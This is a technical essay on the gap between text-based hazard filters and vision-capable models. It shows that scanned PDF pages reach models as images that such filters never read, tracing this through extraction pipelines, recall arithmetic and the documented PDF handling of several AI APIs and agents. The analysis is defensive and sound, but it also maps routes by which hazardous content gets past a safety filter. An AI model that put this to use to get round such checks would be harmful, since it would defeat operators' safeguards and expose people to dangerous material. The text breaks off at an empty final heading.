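# Scanned PDFs and page images that text-based hazard filters do not read

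## How PDF pages reach a model and where a hazard filter reads them

Many AI systems answer questions using retrieval, in which software finds documents on the web or in a private collection and puts them into the model's context, the material from which a language model composes its reply. Some operators add a hazard filter, a classifier that screens the retrieved material for dangerous content before the model receives it. A filter that classifies text needs characters to work on, but a PDF, a common format for reports and papers, may not contain any. A scanned page is stored as an image, so software that copies text out of the file gets nothing from it, while a vision-capable model, one that accepts images as well as text, can read the page.

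### Why operators screen what a model retrieves

A developer who wants to keep a model from knowing about a dangerous subject can remove documents about it from the training data, or apply unlearning, which is further training meant to erase what the model already knows. Neither measure stops the model from using a document supplied later in a prompt. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued that a model that learns well from its context can reason about a concept absent from its training once a prompt describes it, so content filtering is needed even after perfect erasure. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in biology. They removed text on dual-use biology from a training set, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers.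 The filtered models knew little about the subject on their own but answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

That test is easy because the researchers asked for questions that a layperson could answer trivially with the abstract in hand. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no direct comparison, on complex real tasks, between ignorant and well-informed models that use retrieval. The biology paper itself includes the objection that anyone who can give a model a search tool can use the tool without the model, which may then add little. This objection is fair for a question that one abstract answers, but it seems weaker when the task requires finding and combining many passages.

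Ordinary models, with no deliberate gaps in their training, also depend on the documents. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles. The models answered 6 to 26 percent correctly without documents and 41 to 91 percent with the right article in the context. With articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, they answered 4 to 19 percent correctly, and three of the five did worse than with no documents. A filter therefore most needs to catch the passage with the answer, which may be on one page of a long file.

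Unlearning sometimes gives partial protection by accident. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used six methods to erase invented author biographies from two models, then supplied the erased facts in the prompt. Every method damaged the models' use of those facts. On the smaller model, three methods drove performance to almost zero, while the two gentlest reduced it by a little over 15 percent. The damage can be reversed by adding a term to the training objective, which raised the average score on that model from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped the models of O'Brien and colleagues from using the abstracts until the researchers also fine-tuned the models. A filter on retrieved material works regardless of how the developer trained the model, provided that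 the operator, not the user, controls the pipeline.

### What a PDF contains

A PDF file is a set of instructions for drawing pages, with commands that place characters, lines and images at set positions. The format is designed to make pages look the same on every screen and printer. *FinePDFs* (2025), an account by the AI company Hugging Face of extracting text from PDFs across the web, contrasts it with HTML, which organizes a page as a tree of labelled parts. A PDF doesn't have to mark which words form a heading, a footer or a paragraph.

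Even plain text can be awkward to extract from a PDF. *Extract Text from a PDF*, part of the documentation for the Python library pypdf, gives an example in which the word "document" is stored as five fragments (do, cu, m, en, t) separated by numbers that adjust the spacing. A parser is software that opens the file, gathers such fragments and copies them out as running text. The characters it can copy directly from the file make up the text layer. A page does not need a text layer to show legible writing. A single command can paint an image of the writing across the whole page, and the file then stores none of it as characters.

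Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text into characters. The extracted text is whatever a parser or OCR returns for a page, including an empty result.

### Born-digital pages, scans and mixtures

A born-digital page is made in a word processor or similar program, and the file stores its characters. A parser copies those characters directly, so it does not confuse an o with a zero, as OCR can. It can still miss words on such a page, for example in a screenshot. In *CCpdf*, Turski, Stanisławek and colleagues (2023) assembled a large collection of web PDFs and treated born-digital files that need OCR as a separate class. They also noted that there is no easy way to detect whether an image contains text.

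A scanned PDF with no text layer consists of image-only pages, which a person can read but cannot select or copy words from. Even a file in PDF/A-1b, a variant of PDF for long-term preservation, may contain only scanned images and no representation of their text, according to the Library of Congress's *Sustainability of Digital Formats*.

Many scanners and archives run OCR and store the text behind the page image, so that readers can search it. The Library of Congress gives the example of Chronicling America, an archive of historic newspapers with one image per page and OCR text for searching. A parser can extract this text, but the text may be poor. OCRmyPDF is a program that adds text layers to scans, and its *Introduction* lists the weaknesses of its OCR engine: it cannot read handwriting, it may join lines across two columns, it does badly on poor scans and unexpected languages, and it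 may report gibberish as text. A parser that later copies this layer cannot detect the errors and, according to the pypdf developers, can add its own. For a filter, this case may be harder to spot than an empty page, because the parser does return text, and only a comparison with the image would show that it is wrong.

Some files combine all of these. A library may put a typed cover sheet in front of a scanned report, or an office may combine letters, printouts and photocopies into one PDF. Debian's manual page for OCRmyPDF describes an option for such files that skips OCR on any page that already contains text. This saves time and preserves good text, but it implies that if a page has a typed header above a scanned body, the body won't be converted to text. Checking whether a file, or even a page, contains text therefore doesn't show whether all of its content can be read as text.

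### Three ways of extracting text

Hugging Face sorts the available tools into three groups. One group, pure parsing, reads the text layer and infers structure from font sizes and positions. It handles more than ten pages a second on one processor core but fails on scans.

Layout pipelines use a small model to detect blocks on the page (paragraphs, tables, captions), then match the stored characters to those blocks and join the pieces. They process less than one page a second on one core. Because they too start from stored characters, their output for a scan depends on whether the pipeline includes OCR and whether someone has switched it on.

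In the third approach, software renders each page as an image, as a PDF viewer would, and a vision-capable model transcribes it. This method does not use a text layer, so it handles scans and born-digital pages the same way. It also gives the best reading order. It needs a graphics processor, on which Hugging Face's team processed about five pages a second. Unlike a parser, the model sometimes invents names, tables or entire pages, and these errors are hard to detect. A downstream filter would then classify text that is not in the document.

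Running OCR on every file would give text-based filters text from scanned pages, and Turski and colleagues describe this as the most common approach in research on document understanding. They instead extracted text directly where they could, to save time and avoid OCR errors. The pypdf developers also advise against OCR for born-digital files. These are good engineering reasons to try direct extraction first, but the difficulty is then deciding which files need more than that.

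Hugging Face's team trained a classifier to make that decision. It examined eight random pages and some properties of the whole file, then sent the PDF to either direct text extraction or OCR. On held-out files it scored 0.71 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. This was better than the simpler rules the team tried and good enough for building a training set, where losing a document does little harm. The same error rate would matter more in a safety check. The classifier also makes one decision for the whole file, even when only some of its pages are scanned.

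### One document, step by step

Suppose a user asks about the foundations of an old bridge, and the best source is a forty-page engineering survey from the 1970s. A library has scanned the survey without OCR and added a typed cover sheet. The steps below are typical, though some builders order them differently.

The system first fetches the file, which at this point is a sequence of bytes containing the cover sheet's characters and thirty-nine photographs.

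A parser then turns the PDF into one string per page. The cover sheet yields a title, a date and a catalogue number. For each of the other pages, the parser returns an empty string, or perhaps a stray character or two. It is working as designed, so it raises no error. Engineers call this a silent failure because the step reports success even though it has failed for the purpose at hand.

OCR may come next. OCRmyPDF, for instance, chooses a resolution for each page, renders it to an image, recognises the characters and writes them back into the PDF as a new text layer. After OCR, the survey consists of forty strings of usable text, with some errors. A default setting can determine whether OCR happens at all. Google Cloud's *Parse and chunk documents*, the guide to a commercial retrieval service named Agent Search, lists the default as a "digital parser" that extracts machine-readable text;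 customers with scans can choose an OCR parser or a layout parser instead. The OCR parser stops after the first 500 pages of a file, and changing the parser affects only documents imported afterwards. In Gemini Enterprise, another Google Cloud product, the layout parser is the default.

Software next splits the extracted text into passages, often of a few paragraphs each, so that the system can later supply only the relevant part of a document. An index then records the passages so that a search can match them to a question. If no OCR has run, the survey produces one short passage, from the cover sheet, and the scanned pages have no entry in the index. They can still reach the model, because a search for the bridge's name can match the cover sheet, and the system may then open the whole file. A user or an agent may also open the PDF directly from a link, without using the index.

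The hazard filter takes a string and returns a score or a label, and the system withholds whatever exceeds a threshold. Developers describe such a filter by its recall, the share of hazardous items that it catches. Recall measured on readable text does not apply to pages from which the filter receives no text. The surrounding software determines what happens to those pages. A system fails open if it lets through material that it could not check, and fails closed if it withholds that material. For the bridge survey, failing closed would withhold a harmless and useful source from the user.

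If the model accepts images, the system may also render the pages from the original file rather than the extracted text. This produces forty page images, in which the cover sheet and the scans are equally legible. OCR would have used the same kind of image, but a system can produce these images for the model without producing them for the filter.

The last step passes the material to the model as text, page images or both. A model that receives only the extracted text gets the cover sheet and can give little information about the foundations. A vision-capable model that receives the page images can read the survey and answer.

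If the bridge survey had been a hazardous document, the filter would have classified a cover sheet and thirty-nine empty strings, while the model would have received thirty-nine readable pages. The filter's approval would not cover those pages, and unless the system separately recorded the failed extraction, its logs would look the same as for a document that someone had checked and found safe.

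## What the order of parsing, OCR and filtering implies

In the bridge example, the filter and the model receive different versions of the same file. A system's design determines which version each one gets, so an engineer can work out without an experiment whether a page the filter didn't read can reach the model. Finding out how often that happens requires counts and tests.

This kind of fault is familiar in software security. MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes one product that handles inputs differently from another and acts wrongly as a result. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, calls this a parser differential and separates it from insufficient recognition, in which the checking logic itself is inadequate. A better classifier would help with insufficient recognition, such as when a filter misjudges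 a readable passage, but not with a page that arrives as an empty string. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, points out that the components may each look free of bugs, as they did with the bridge survey.

MITRE's *CWE-180* gives the usual remedy, which is to convert an input to the form the application will use before checking it. In its example, a program checks that a file path begins with an approved folder and then resolves the path, which may lead outside that folder. The same entry warns against decoding an input twice. A system comes close to doing that when it extracts text for the filter and later renders the original file for the model. MITRE is concerned with attackers, but a scanned page causes a mismatch between what the filter checks and what the model receives even when no attacker is involved.

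### Six arrangements

The table follows one scanned page, with no text layer, through six possible designs.

| Arrangement | What the filter receives | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed text to both | An empty string | The same empty string |
| Parsed text to the filter, text and page images to the model | An empty string | A readable picture of the page |
| OCR text to the filter, page images to the model | A transcription | The picture itself |
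| OCR text to both | A transcription | The same transcription |
| Page images to both | The picture | The same picture |
| Pages without usable text withheld | An empty string | Nothing |

Sending parsed text to both the filter and the model is safe in a narrow sense. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) is one of several works to report that text-layer tools return empty output on true scans, and here the model gets the same empty output as the filter. However, the user gets no help with old scanned reports. A developer can also change this arrangement by accident. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the developer guide for the Claude models, one interface on Amazon's Bedrock service gives Claude only extracted text unless the developer turns on citations, in which case Claude receives each page as both text and an image. If the operator's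 filter still works on extracted text, turning on a setting that appears to concern references lets Claude read scanned pages that the filter cannot.

The bridge survey went through a system that gave parsed text to the filter and page images to the model. Claude's ordinary PDF support also converts every page to an image for the model and supplies the extracted text alongside. Whether the filter misses content that the model sees depends on what the operator sends to the filter. On born-digital pages, the text and the image mostly match, so a developer who tests the system on recent reports will probably not notice a problem.

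Running OCR for the filter while the model keeps the page images lets the filter read much of what it would otherwise miss, but the filter then depends on a transcription that the model does not need. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a vision-capable model transcribed low-resolution scans page by page, and a larger model had to re-read 38 damaged pages, of which three had come out empty and 35 as endless repetition. The repetition occurred on nearly blank, watermarked pages, so those failures probably lost few words. An empty transcription of a full page, however, looks the same to a filter as a correct transcription of a blank one. OCR also returns only the labels of a diagram, while the model receives the drawing.

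If the model gets the same OCR text as the filter, it has no characters that the filter lacked, so a paragraph that OCR drops is missing for both. But a large model may still work out the meaning of a garbled sentence that a small classifier scores as noise. The model also loses the figures and layout that page images would have given it.

The cost of OCR was once a strong argument against this design but is now a weaker one. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a collection of German academic web text, reports running OCR on every page of 15.0 million PDFs in about 10,000 hours of processing on H100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor, or roughly 2.4 seconds per file. A service can reduce the cost further by running OCR on only some pages. Firecrawl, a company that fetches web pages for AI systems, describes a parser that does this in *What is the difference between scanned and text-based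 PDFs for data extraction?* The parser sends only image-only pages to the graphics processor, and Firecrawl charges customers the same for them as for text pages.

An operator who chooses OCR should still confirm that it runs. PyMuPDF's *OCR Plugins* documents a tool that converts PDFs to text for language models. If the computer has no OCR engine installed, the tool by default displays a warning and processes the document without OCR. It raises an error only if the developer has set it to force OCR on every page. The default is harmless if the filter and the model both receive the tool's output, because both then get the same parsed text. If the model receives page images instead, it can again see text that the filter does not receive.

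A classifier that accepts page images can check the same input as the model, provided it gets every page at a legible resolution. If the model also gets extracted text, as Claude does, the classifier needs that text too. But a classifier can accept an image without being able to read the text in it. *SafeVision* (2025), an image filter, drew its training data from a large collection of general web images, which its developers sorted into ten unsafe categories with the help of other models. Such training teaches a classifier what unsafe pictures look like, but a page of dangerous instructions looks much like a page of a tax form, since both are black print on white paper.

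The last arrangement withholds unread pages from the model. Designers in other areas make similar choices. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), a screen for chemical misuse, rejects truncated inputs and sends exact ties to review. *SiPaKosa* (2026), a collection of Buddhist texts, sets aside pages with an OCR confidence score below 0.7 for someone to check later. Withholding pages works only if the software detects that it failed to read them, and it may not. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026), one parser recorded damaged files as successes with empty output.

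Only giving the filter and the model the same input, whether characters or images, guarantees by design that the filter receives everything the model receives. Withholding guarantees this only if the test for "usable text" is right. None of the six designs guarantees that the filter will recognise a hazard in what it receives.

### How unread pages change recall

The effect of the gap on a filter's recall takes one line of arithmetic. Let s be the share of hazardous pages that are image-only, r_t the filter's recall on pages with text, and r_i its recall on image-only pages. Overall recall R is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of page is:

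R = (1 − s)·r_t + s·r_i

Consider an example with 1,000 hazardous pages, s = 0.3 and r_t = 0.95. These values and the OCR figure below are illustrative, not measured. Of the 1,000 pages, 700 have text, and the filter misses 5 percent of those, or 35. The other 300 are scans, and their outcome depends on how the system treats them.

| Treatment of scans | r_i | Hazardous pages that pass | R | Harmless pages lost, of 100,000 |
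|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter gets empty text, model gets images | 0 | 335 | 66.5% | 0 |
| Filter gets OCR text | 0.85 | 80 | 92% | 0 |
| System withholds every scan | 1 | 35 | 96.5% | 30,000 |

The 1 in the last row means that the system withholds every scan, without the filter recognising anything in them. The final column counts only harmless scans withheld because the system could not check them, and it assumes that scans are as common among harmless pages as among hazardous ones. Withholding 30,000 harmless pages to stop the last 45 hazardous ones would be hard to defend for a general search tool, though perhaps not for a system that serves a small, sensitive collection.

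Recall measured on a test set made only of text would be 95 percent in all three cases. This differs from the true recall by r_t − R = s·(r_t − r_i), which is 28.5 percentage points when the filter receives nothing from scans and 3 points with OCR. A developer can't see this difference in the test results, because neither s nor r_i affects them.

The formula also shows that, in this example, adding OCR helps more than improving the text classifier. With r_i at zero, recall can't exceed 1 − s, here 70 percent, however good the classifier becomes. Raising r_t from 0.95 to 0.99 would be hard, and would only reduce the number of hazardous pages that pass from 335 to 307. Adding OCR of middling quality reduces it to 80.

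An operator can also combine the measures by running OCR first and withholding only the pages on which it fails. If OCR failed outright on one scan in twenty, the operator would lose 1,500 harmless pages instead of 30,000. Hazardous pages that OCR transcribes but the filter misjudges would still pass.

The weak point in any real estimate is s, the share of hazardous pages that are scans. The share of scans in a general collection may be a poor guide to it. Old technical reports are more likely to be scans than recent web pages, so a hazard found mainly in old reports would have a high s. The share among harmless pages varies too. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) describes a corpus in which 853 of 10,507 pages, or 8.1 percent, went to OCR. At that rate, withholding every scan would remove about 8,100 of every 100,000 harmless pages.

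The calculation also treats each page separately. But some systems withhold a whole file when one page exceeds the threshold, so readable pages can cause scanned ones to be withheld too. A report with thirty typed pages and ten scanned plates may be withheld because of the typed pages alone. The bridge survey's cover sheet would not have this effect.

### Why the check must cover each page

A check on the whole file shows whether a PDF contains any text, so the bridge survey would pass because of its cover sheet alone. The cover could also prevent OCR of the scanned pages. According to OCRmyPDF's *Advanced features*, the program by default exits without changing the PDF if any page seems to have text. This avoids needlessly processing born-digital files and files that have already been through OCR. A pipeline that carried on with the unmodified survey would have no text for any of the scans.

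Hugging Face's classifier samples eight pages per file, so it can miss scanned pages in a file that is mostly born-digital. If three pages of a forty-page report are scanned, a random sample of eight has about a 50 percent chance of missing all three. If only one page is scanned, the chance of missing it is 80 percent. Hugging Face's team set the threshold to send most scanned files to OCR within a fixed budget, but a hazard filter has to account for the specific page the model will receive.

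Some tools already decide page by page whether to run OCR. According to *Class PDFParserConfig.OCRStrategyAuto*, a page of Apache Tika's documentation, this widely used text extractor runs OCR on a page that has too few characters, or too many characters with no known Unicode equivalent. In an Apache Tika sample configuration, the automatic setting is described as trying OCR on pages with fewer than ten characters. A typed date and page number above a scanned letter would exceed that minimum, so the page could be skipped. A minimum of one character would miss even more scanned pages because, as the pypdf developers warn, a scanned page may return a little text, or text that only looks empty.

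Counting characters needs a second measurement, such as how much of the page an image covers. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* defines a scanned page as one with fewer than 40 characters and an image over more than 80 percent of its area. Requiring both avoids labelling a page as scanned merely because it has a large photograph beside full text. To decide what to send to OCR, the system uses image area alone. This catches a scan under a typed header but also runs OCR on some pages that don't need it, and it misses a scanned letter that fills only half a page because the image is too small.

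*OCRia-nano-1* (2026) describes its software, LiteParse, which checks each page for scans, image-only regions and garbled text. On a mixed page, LiteParse blanks out the words that the text layer already supplies and runs OCR on the rest of the picture. The extracted text then includes both the header and the letter beneath it. This is the most useful of these designs for a filter, because having some text on a page no longer causes the rest to go unread.

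A page's text layer may also contain the wrong characters. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) includes instructions for AI agents that copy tables from clinical trial protocols. The agent must first run a program that classifies the page as having a clean text layer, an unusable one, or none. According to the instructions, a broken encoding produces well-formed rows full of wrong characters, which people and agents accept because they look plausible. PyMuPDF recommends OCR when more than 10 percent of a page's characters are replacement marks, the symbols that software inserts for characters it can't decode. That rule would probably miss a text layer in which every letter has become some other valid letter.

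A page-level record also allows a simple audit. The system can log whether the filter received parsed text, OCR text or nothing usable for each page, then compare the number of pages with usable text to the number of pages the model received. For the bridge survey, the log would show that the filter received usable text for one page, while the model received forty pages.

### Objections that the gap matters little

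A hazard filter on retrieved documents is rarely the only safeguard, and a critic may say that the others compensate for the pages it does not read.

The best version of this argument is that a dangerous fact, however it reached the model, normally reaches the user as text, which a classifier can screen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an advanced system of this kind at Anthropic. Its exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the input that led to it, so it can recognise a harmful answer that would look innocent alone. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts to break the safeguards, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older design that screened inputs and outputs separately. The final system adds probes, which are small classifiers that work on the model's internal activations. Those activations result from everything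 the model has processed, including page images, so a probe necessarily works from the same input as the model.

This addresses much of the problem, and an operator who can adopt only one measure might reasonably choose it over OCR. But an exchange classifier that gets the documents as extracted text receives the same empty pages as the retrieval filter, so it must judge the answer without its source. A probe avoids that problem, but one trained on typed conversations may not respond to the same subject when it arrives as an image. The attempts to break the system used prompts written to draw out detailed answers to eight questions, which is a different task from screening a scan that a search tool has fetched. An agent may also use a document to write code or choose a setting without restating the dangerous part.

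Even a good output screen doesn't change the ratio of harmful answers between the two systems. Suppose it stops nine in ten harmful answers, regardless of where the material came from. If each page in the worked example led to one harmful answer, about 34 would get through from the 335 unscreened pages in the system with the gap, and about 4 from the 35 in the system without it. Both numbers are much smaller than they would be without the output screen, as the critic argues, but the system with the gap still lets through nearly ten times as many harmful answers.

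Another objection is that the model may refuse to help. The best support for this is circuit breaking, which stopped the models of O'Brien and colleagues from using biology abstracts in the prompt. But it quickly lost its effect on what the models knew when the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text, the kind of harmless further training many companies do. The models also accepted only text, so the experiment can't show whether the protection would extend to page images.

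Ordinary refusal requires the model to notice a hazard and then act on it. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested these steps separately on three vision-capable models with 60 pairs of images. The models correctly answered a question about what the images showed for 48 to 51 pairs, but judged safety correctly for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it had still perceived the relevant detail. A badly placed threshold may explain part of this, because the models' scores ranked safe and unsafe images fairly well. The images showed scenes rather than pages of print, so the result is at most suggestive for scans. *VisualLeakBench* (2026), which is closer to the case of a scan, reports that models readily transcribe harmful text from user-supplied images, though refusals vary by model. A request to summarise an attached report gives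 a model little sign of a hazard until it has read the report.

A filter that can't read scans leaves a gap even when the same content exists elsewhere as text. The filter can catch the text copy, but if the system retrieves the scan instead, the model may explain, translate or combine its contents for someone who could not have done so alone. A determined person can find the text copy without the model, which may count against hazard filters in general, but it is a poor reason to tolerate the gap once an operator has decided to run one.

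Some documents may have no text copy. In 2016, Free Law Project's *Extracting Text from Our Collection of PACER Documents* reported about a million PDFs of American court records that consisted only of images. *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents* (2026) describes more than 60,000 PDFs of scanned pages from Czech archaeological institutes, with nearly 650,000 pages dating from about 1920 to 2020. These sources show that archives hold large quantities of scanned material, much of it from before word processors. Neither source shows that the contents are unavailable elsewhere, and neither collection is dangerous.

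The critic is also right that fewer scanned pages reach a model, because a text index has no entry for them. This protection fails when a title or a link leads to the file, as with the bridge survey, and it weakens as retrieval systems begin to index page images directly.

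## How AI services and agents are documented to read PDFs

The service that runs a model and any software in between determine whether the model receives a scanned page as an image. Several large developers document how their systems handle PDFs, and most of those systems send page images to the model by default.

### PDFs attached to a request

The Claude API, the interface through which developers' programs send text and files to Claude, gives the model an image of every PDF page along with the extracted text. As of November 2026, Anthropic's guide lists this feature as always on and available for every model. A request can contain up to 600 pages, or 100 if the model's context holds fewer than a million tokens (the units in which services measure text and images), so all forty pages of the bridge survey would fit under either limit.

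OpenAI's API also sends both text and page images if the model has vision, as GPT-4o and later models do. OpenAI's *File inputs*, also as of November 2026, describes a setting that controls how much visual detail the images keep. The setting defaults to high detail for GPT-5.6 and later models and to low detail for earlier ones. It doesn't affect the extracted text, so low detail does little harm on a typed page. On a scan, however, the model may have only the image, and low detail could make small print illegible. Switching to a newer model might therefore make old scans readable without any other change to the code.

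For Word and PowerPoint files, by contrast, OpenAI's API extracts only the text and drops embedded pictures and charts, so neither the model nor a text filter gets the words in a scan pasted into a Word document. OpenAI advises developers who need the charts to convert the file to PDF first. The conversion also gives the model a picture of any scanned page in the file, but a filter that copies out the text layer still doesn't get the words in the scan.

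Google's Gemini models process PDFs of up to 1,000 pages with "native vision" (Google guide, September 2026). Each page counts as 258 tokens. The system shrinks large pages to fit within 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and enlarges small ones to 768 by 768. Starting with Gemini 3, Google also extracts the PDF's embedded text and supplies it to the model at no charge. Other file types reach Gemini as plain text, without their charts or formatting. Google's usage figures count PDF pages as images, so an operator can confirm after a request that the model received pictures.

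When an operator screens only parsed text and attaches the original PDF, all three APIs therefore give the model page images that the filter has not read by default. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately the models read these images.

A vision-capable model doesn't always get the images, however. According to an Anthropic help page (March 2026), Claude analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages in the Claude app, as opposed to the API, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. If the app works as described, Claude could read a 100-page scan but would get almost nothing from a 101-page scan.

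### The citations setting in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that runs Claude and models from other companies. Developers can call a model through InvokeModel, which uses the model's own request format, or through Converse, which uses one format for all models. Amazon's *Inference using Converse API* recommends Converse because developers can write their code once and use it with different models.

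AWS's *Citations API and PDF support for Claude models now in Amazon Bedrock* (June 2025) announced features that let Claude link its statements to passages in a source document and analyse the visual content of PDFs. The Converse interface gave Claude page images only when the developer turned on citations, but InvokeModel had no such condition. In May 2026, Anthropic's guide estimated that a three-page PDF used about 1,000 tokens as text alone and about 7,000 with the images. These figures are rough, since the same guide puts text alone at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens a page.

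AWS's reference page for *CitationsConfig* describes the setting only as a way to let the model cite source documents. Someone who turned it on so that users could check answers might first notice the change when they see the bill.

Soon after the announcement, one developer tested the behaviour and published the results on Qiita, a Japanese site for programmers, in *BedrockのPDFサポートについて検証しましたが、、* (roughly, "I tested Bedrock's PDF support, but..."). The developer saved an image of Amazon's announcement as a PDF with no text and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to summarise it. Through Converse without citations, Claude replied that the document seemed to be blank and might need OCR. With citations on, Claude summarised the announcement and reproduced whole sentences from it. That response contained no citations, so the setting's only useful effect in this test was to let Claude read the page. Claude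 also gave a good summary through InvokeModel. The test covered only one file and one model, but the results match Anthropic's explanation.

It is unclear whether Converse still works this way. By November 2026 Anthropic had removed the explanation from its PDF guide, and Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* states only that both interfaces support PDFs. Amazon may have removed the condition, or Anthropic may have shortened its documentation.

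### OpenClaw's 200-character rule

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. Its PDF tool sends a document to a model and returns the model's analysis to the agent as text. OpenClaw's *PDF tool* (as of December 1, 2026) describes this process in enough detail to trace one file through it.

The agent supplies up to ten PDFs, as file paths or web links, and a question about them. To choose a model, the tool first tries any the user has set for PDFs, then any set for images, and otherwise prefers a provider that accepts PDF files directly.

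If the chosen model comes from Anthropic or Google, the tool uses its native mode, which sends the raw file to the provider's API. The provider then prepares the text and page images. The user can't restrict the analysis to certain pages in this mode. A text filter inside the agent would need its own parser or OCR, because native mode sends the file rather than extracted text.

For every other provider, the tool uses a fallback mode. It extracts the text of up to 20 pages and renders any page with fewer than 200 extracted characters as an image. It then sends the model all the extracted text, any images and the question.

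The table shows how the rule applies to four kinds of page, assuming a text filter receives the same extracted text. The character counts are illustrative.

| Page | Extracted characters | What the text filter receives | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full typed page | 2,500 | The whole text | The whole text, no image |
| Scan with no text layer | 0 | Nothing | An image of the page |
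| Scanned letter under a typed date and page number | 30 | The date and number | The date and number, and an image of the page |
| Scanned letter under a long typed heading | 250 | The heading | The heading, no image |

The rule is a sensible way to avoid the cost of images on pages where text is enough, while supplying them where it isn't. But it also means the model receives images of the pages that give a text filter little to read.

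The last row shows a page where the model also misses the letter. This is a loss for the user, but it doesn't create a gap between what the filter and the model read.

Two thresholds that are each sensible can also combine to keep scanned text from a filter. The sample configuration for Apache Tika, described earlier, runs OCR on pages with fewer than ten characters. If an operator used it to prepare text for a filter in front of OpenClaw, Tika would not run OCR on a scanned page with 30 typed characters, but OpenClaw would still send an image because the page has so little text.

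The images may not be legible, because all the rendered pages share a budget of 4 million pixels. If twenty scanned pages split it equally, each would get 200,000 pixels. A US letter page would then measure about 390 by 510 pixels, or 46 dots per inch, whereas offices commonly scan text at 300. A single scanned page could use the whole budget and reach about 207 dots per inch. The gap between what the model and the filter can read is therefore probably widest for a file with only a few scanned pages, while a long scan may be unreadable to both.

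In fallback mode with default settings, OpenClaw would process only twenty of the bridge survey's forty pages and tell both models that the analysis was partial. The cover sheet's title, date and catalogue number would probably total fewer than 200 characters, so the tool would render all twenty pages at the low resolution. In native mode, the provider would receive the whole file.

OpenClaw's instructions also say that if rendering fails or the model accepts only text, the tool drops the images and continues with whatever text it has. It reports an error if a text-only model would receive no text, but the text on a cover sheet would be enough to avoid that error. The model would then answer from the cover sheet alone. The instructions say the tool gives a notice when page, text or image limits cut the material short, but not whether it does so when rendering fails. These failures are fairly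 harmless for a hazard filter, because the model doesn't receive the page that the filter couldn't read.

In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described the 200-character test as applying to the extracted text as a whole, so a typed introduction of a few paragraphs would have exceeded the limit and kept every later scan in the file from the model. The current version tests each page separately and specifies that a page full of text doesn't stop other pages from becoming images. The update is a clear improvement for users whose files mix typed and scanned pages, but for an operator with a text filter, it would have opened a gap on those files without any change to the filter.

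How OpenClaw reads a PDF also depends on the model. Its example configuration names a Claude model as the first choice for PDFs and an OpenAI model as the substitute. If Claude is unavailable, the same file moves from native mode to fallback mode, and the model no longer receives images of typed pages. This omission comes from OpenClaw rather than the model, since OpenAI's own API would have supplied those images.

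Because the tool returns a written analysis, a filter on its output has text to classify even when the source is a scan. However, that text is an answer to a question, and it may leave out or rephrase what was on the page.

### Web fetch and file search

In the examples so far, someone already has the PDF, but in retrieval the system finds the file itself. Anthropic offers developers a web fetch tool for this, which lets Claude open a link from the user or from an earlier search.

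In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* was unclear about whether Claude receives a fetched PDF as text or as a file. Its list of steps included "automatic text extraction" for PDFs, which suggests that Claude receives text. But its sample output for a PDF contained the file itself in a document block, the part of a message that holds an attached file. The sample for an ordinary web page contained plain text.

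The newer Traditional Chinese edition, Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具* (November 2026), resolves this. It no longer mentions text extraction in that step and says that the API returns the PDF as encoded data and handles it like a directly attached PDF. Together with Anthropic's PDF guide, this means Claude should receive an image of every page in a fetched PDF. An operator relying on the June wording could have concluded that a scan would reach Claude as an empty string.

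Developers can cap how many tokens of fetched text enter the context, but the cap does not apply to PDFs. A PDF that would push the request over the page or size limit produces an error instead.

Developers using Anthropic's web fetch tool can't run a classifier on a fetched file before Claude receives it, because the API fetches the file on Anthropic's servers and inserts it into the conversation during the request. They can allow or block particular websites, but filtering the files themselves would require a separate fetching tool that they control. Bedrock doesn't support web fetch, so developers there already have to supply such a tool.

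In newer versions of web fetch, Claude can write and run code that selects the relevant parts of a document before they enter its context. Anthropic recommends this for long PDFs. If the code only copied the text layer, it would get nothing from a scan. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the code can run OCR or pass on page images. In the latest version, a developer can have the API omit fetched material from its response once the code has used it. This keeps responses short, but a developer who checks documents afterwards would no longer have the file.

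For retrieval over large files, OpenAI directs developers to a separate tool called File Search. OpenAI's description of models receiving both text and page images covers PDFs that a developer attaches to a request, so it doesn't establish how File Search treats scans. Google's description of native vision likewise covers PDFs passed directly to Gemini. It would be risky to assume that search works the same way, because Agent Search, the Google Cloud service described earlier, extracts only machine-readable text by default. A company that indexes its archive there could find that scans never appear in search results, yet Gemini could still read one when a user attaches it.

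### Details the documentation leaves out

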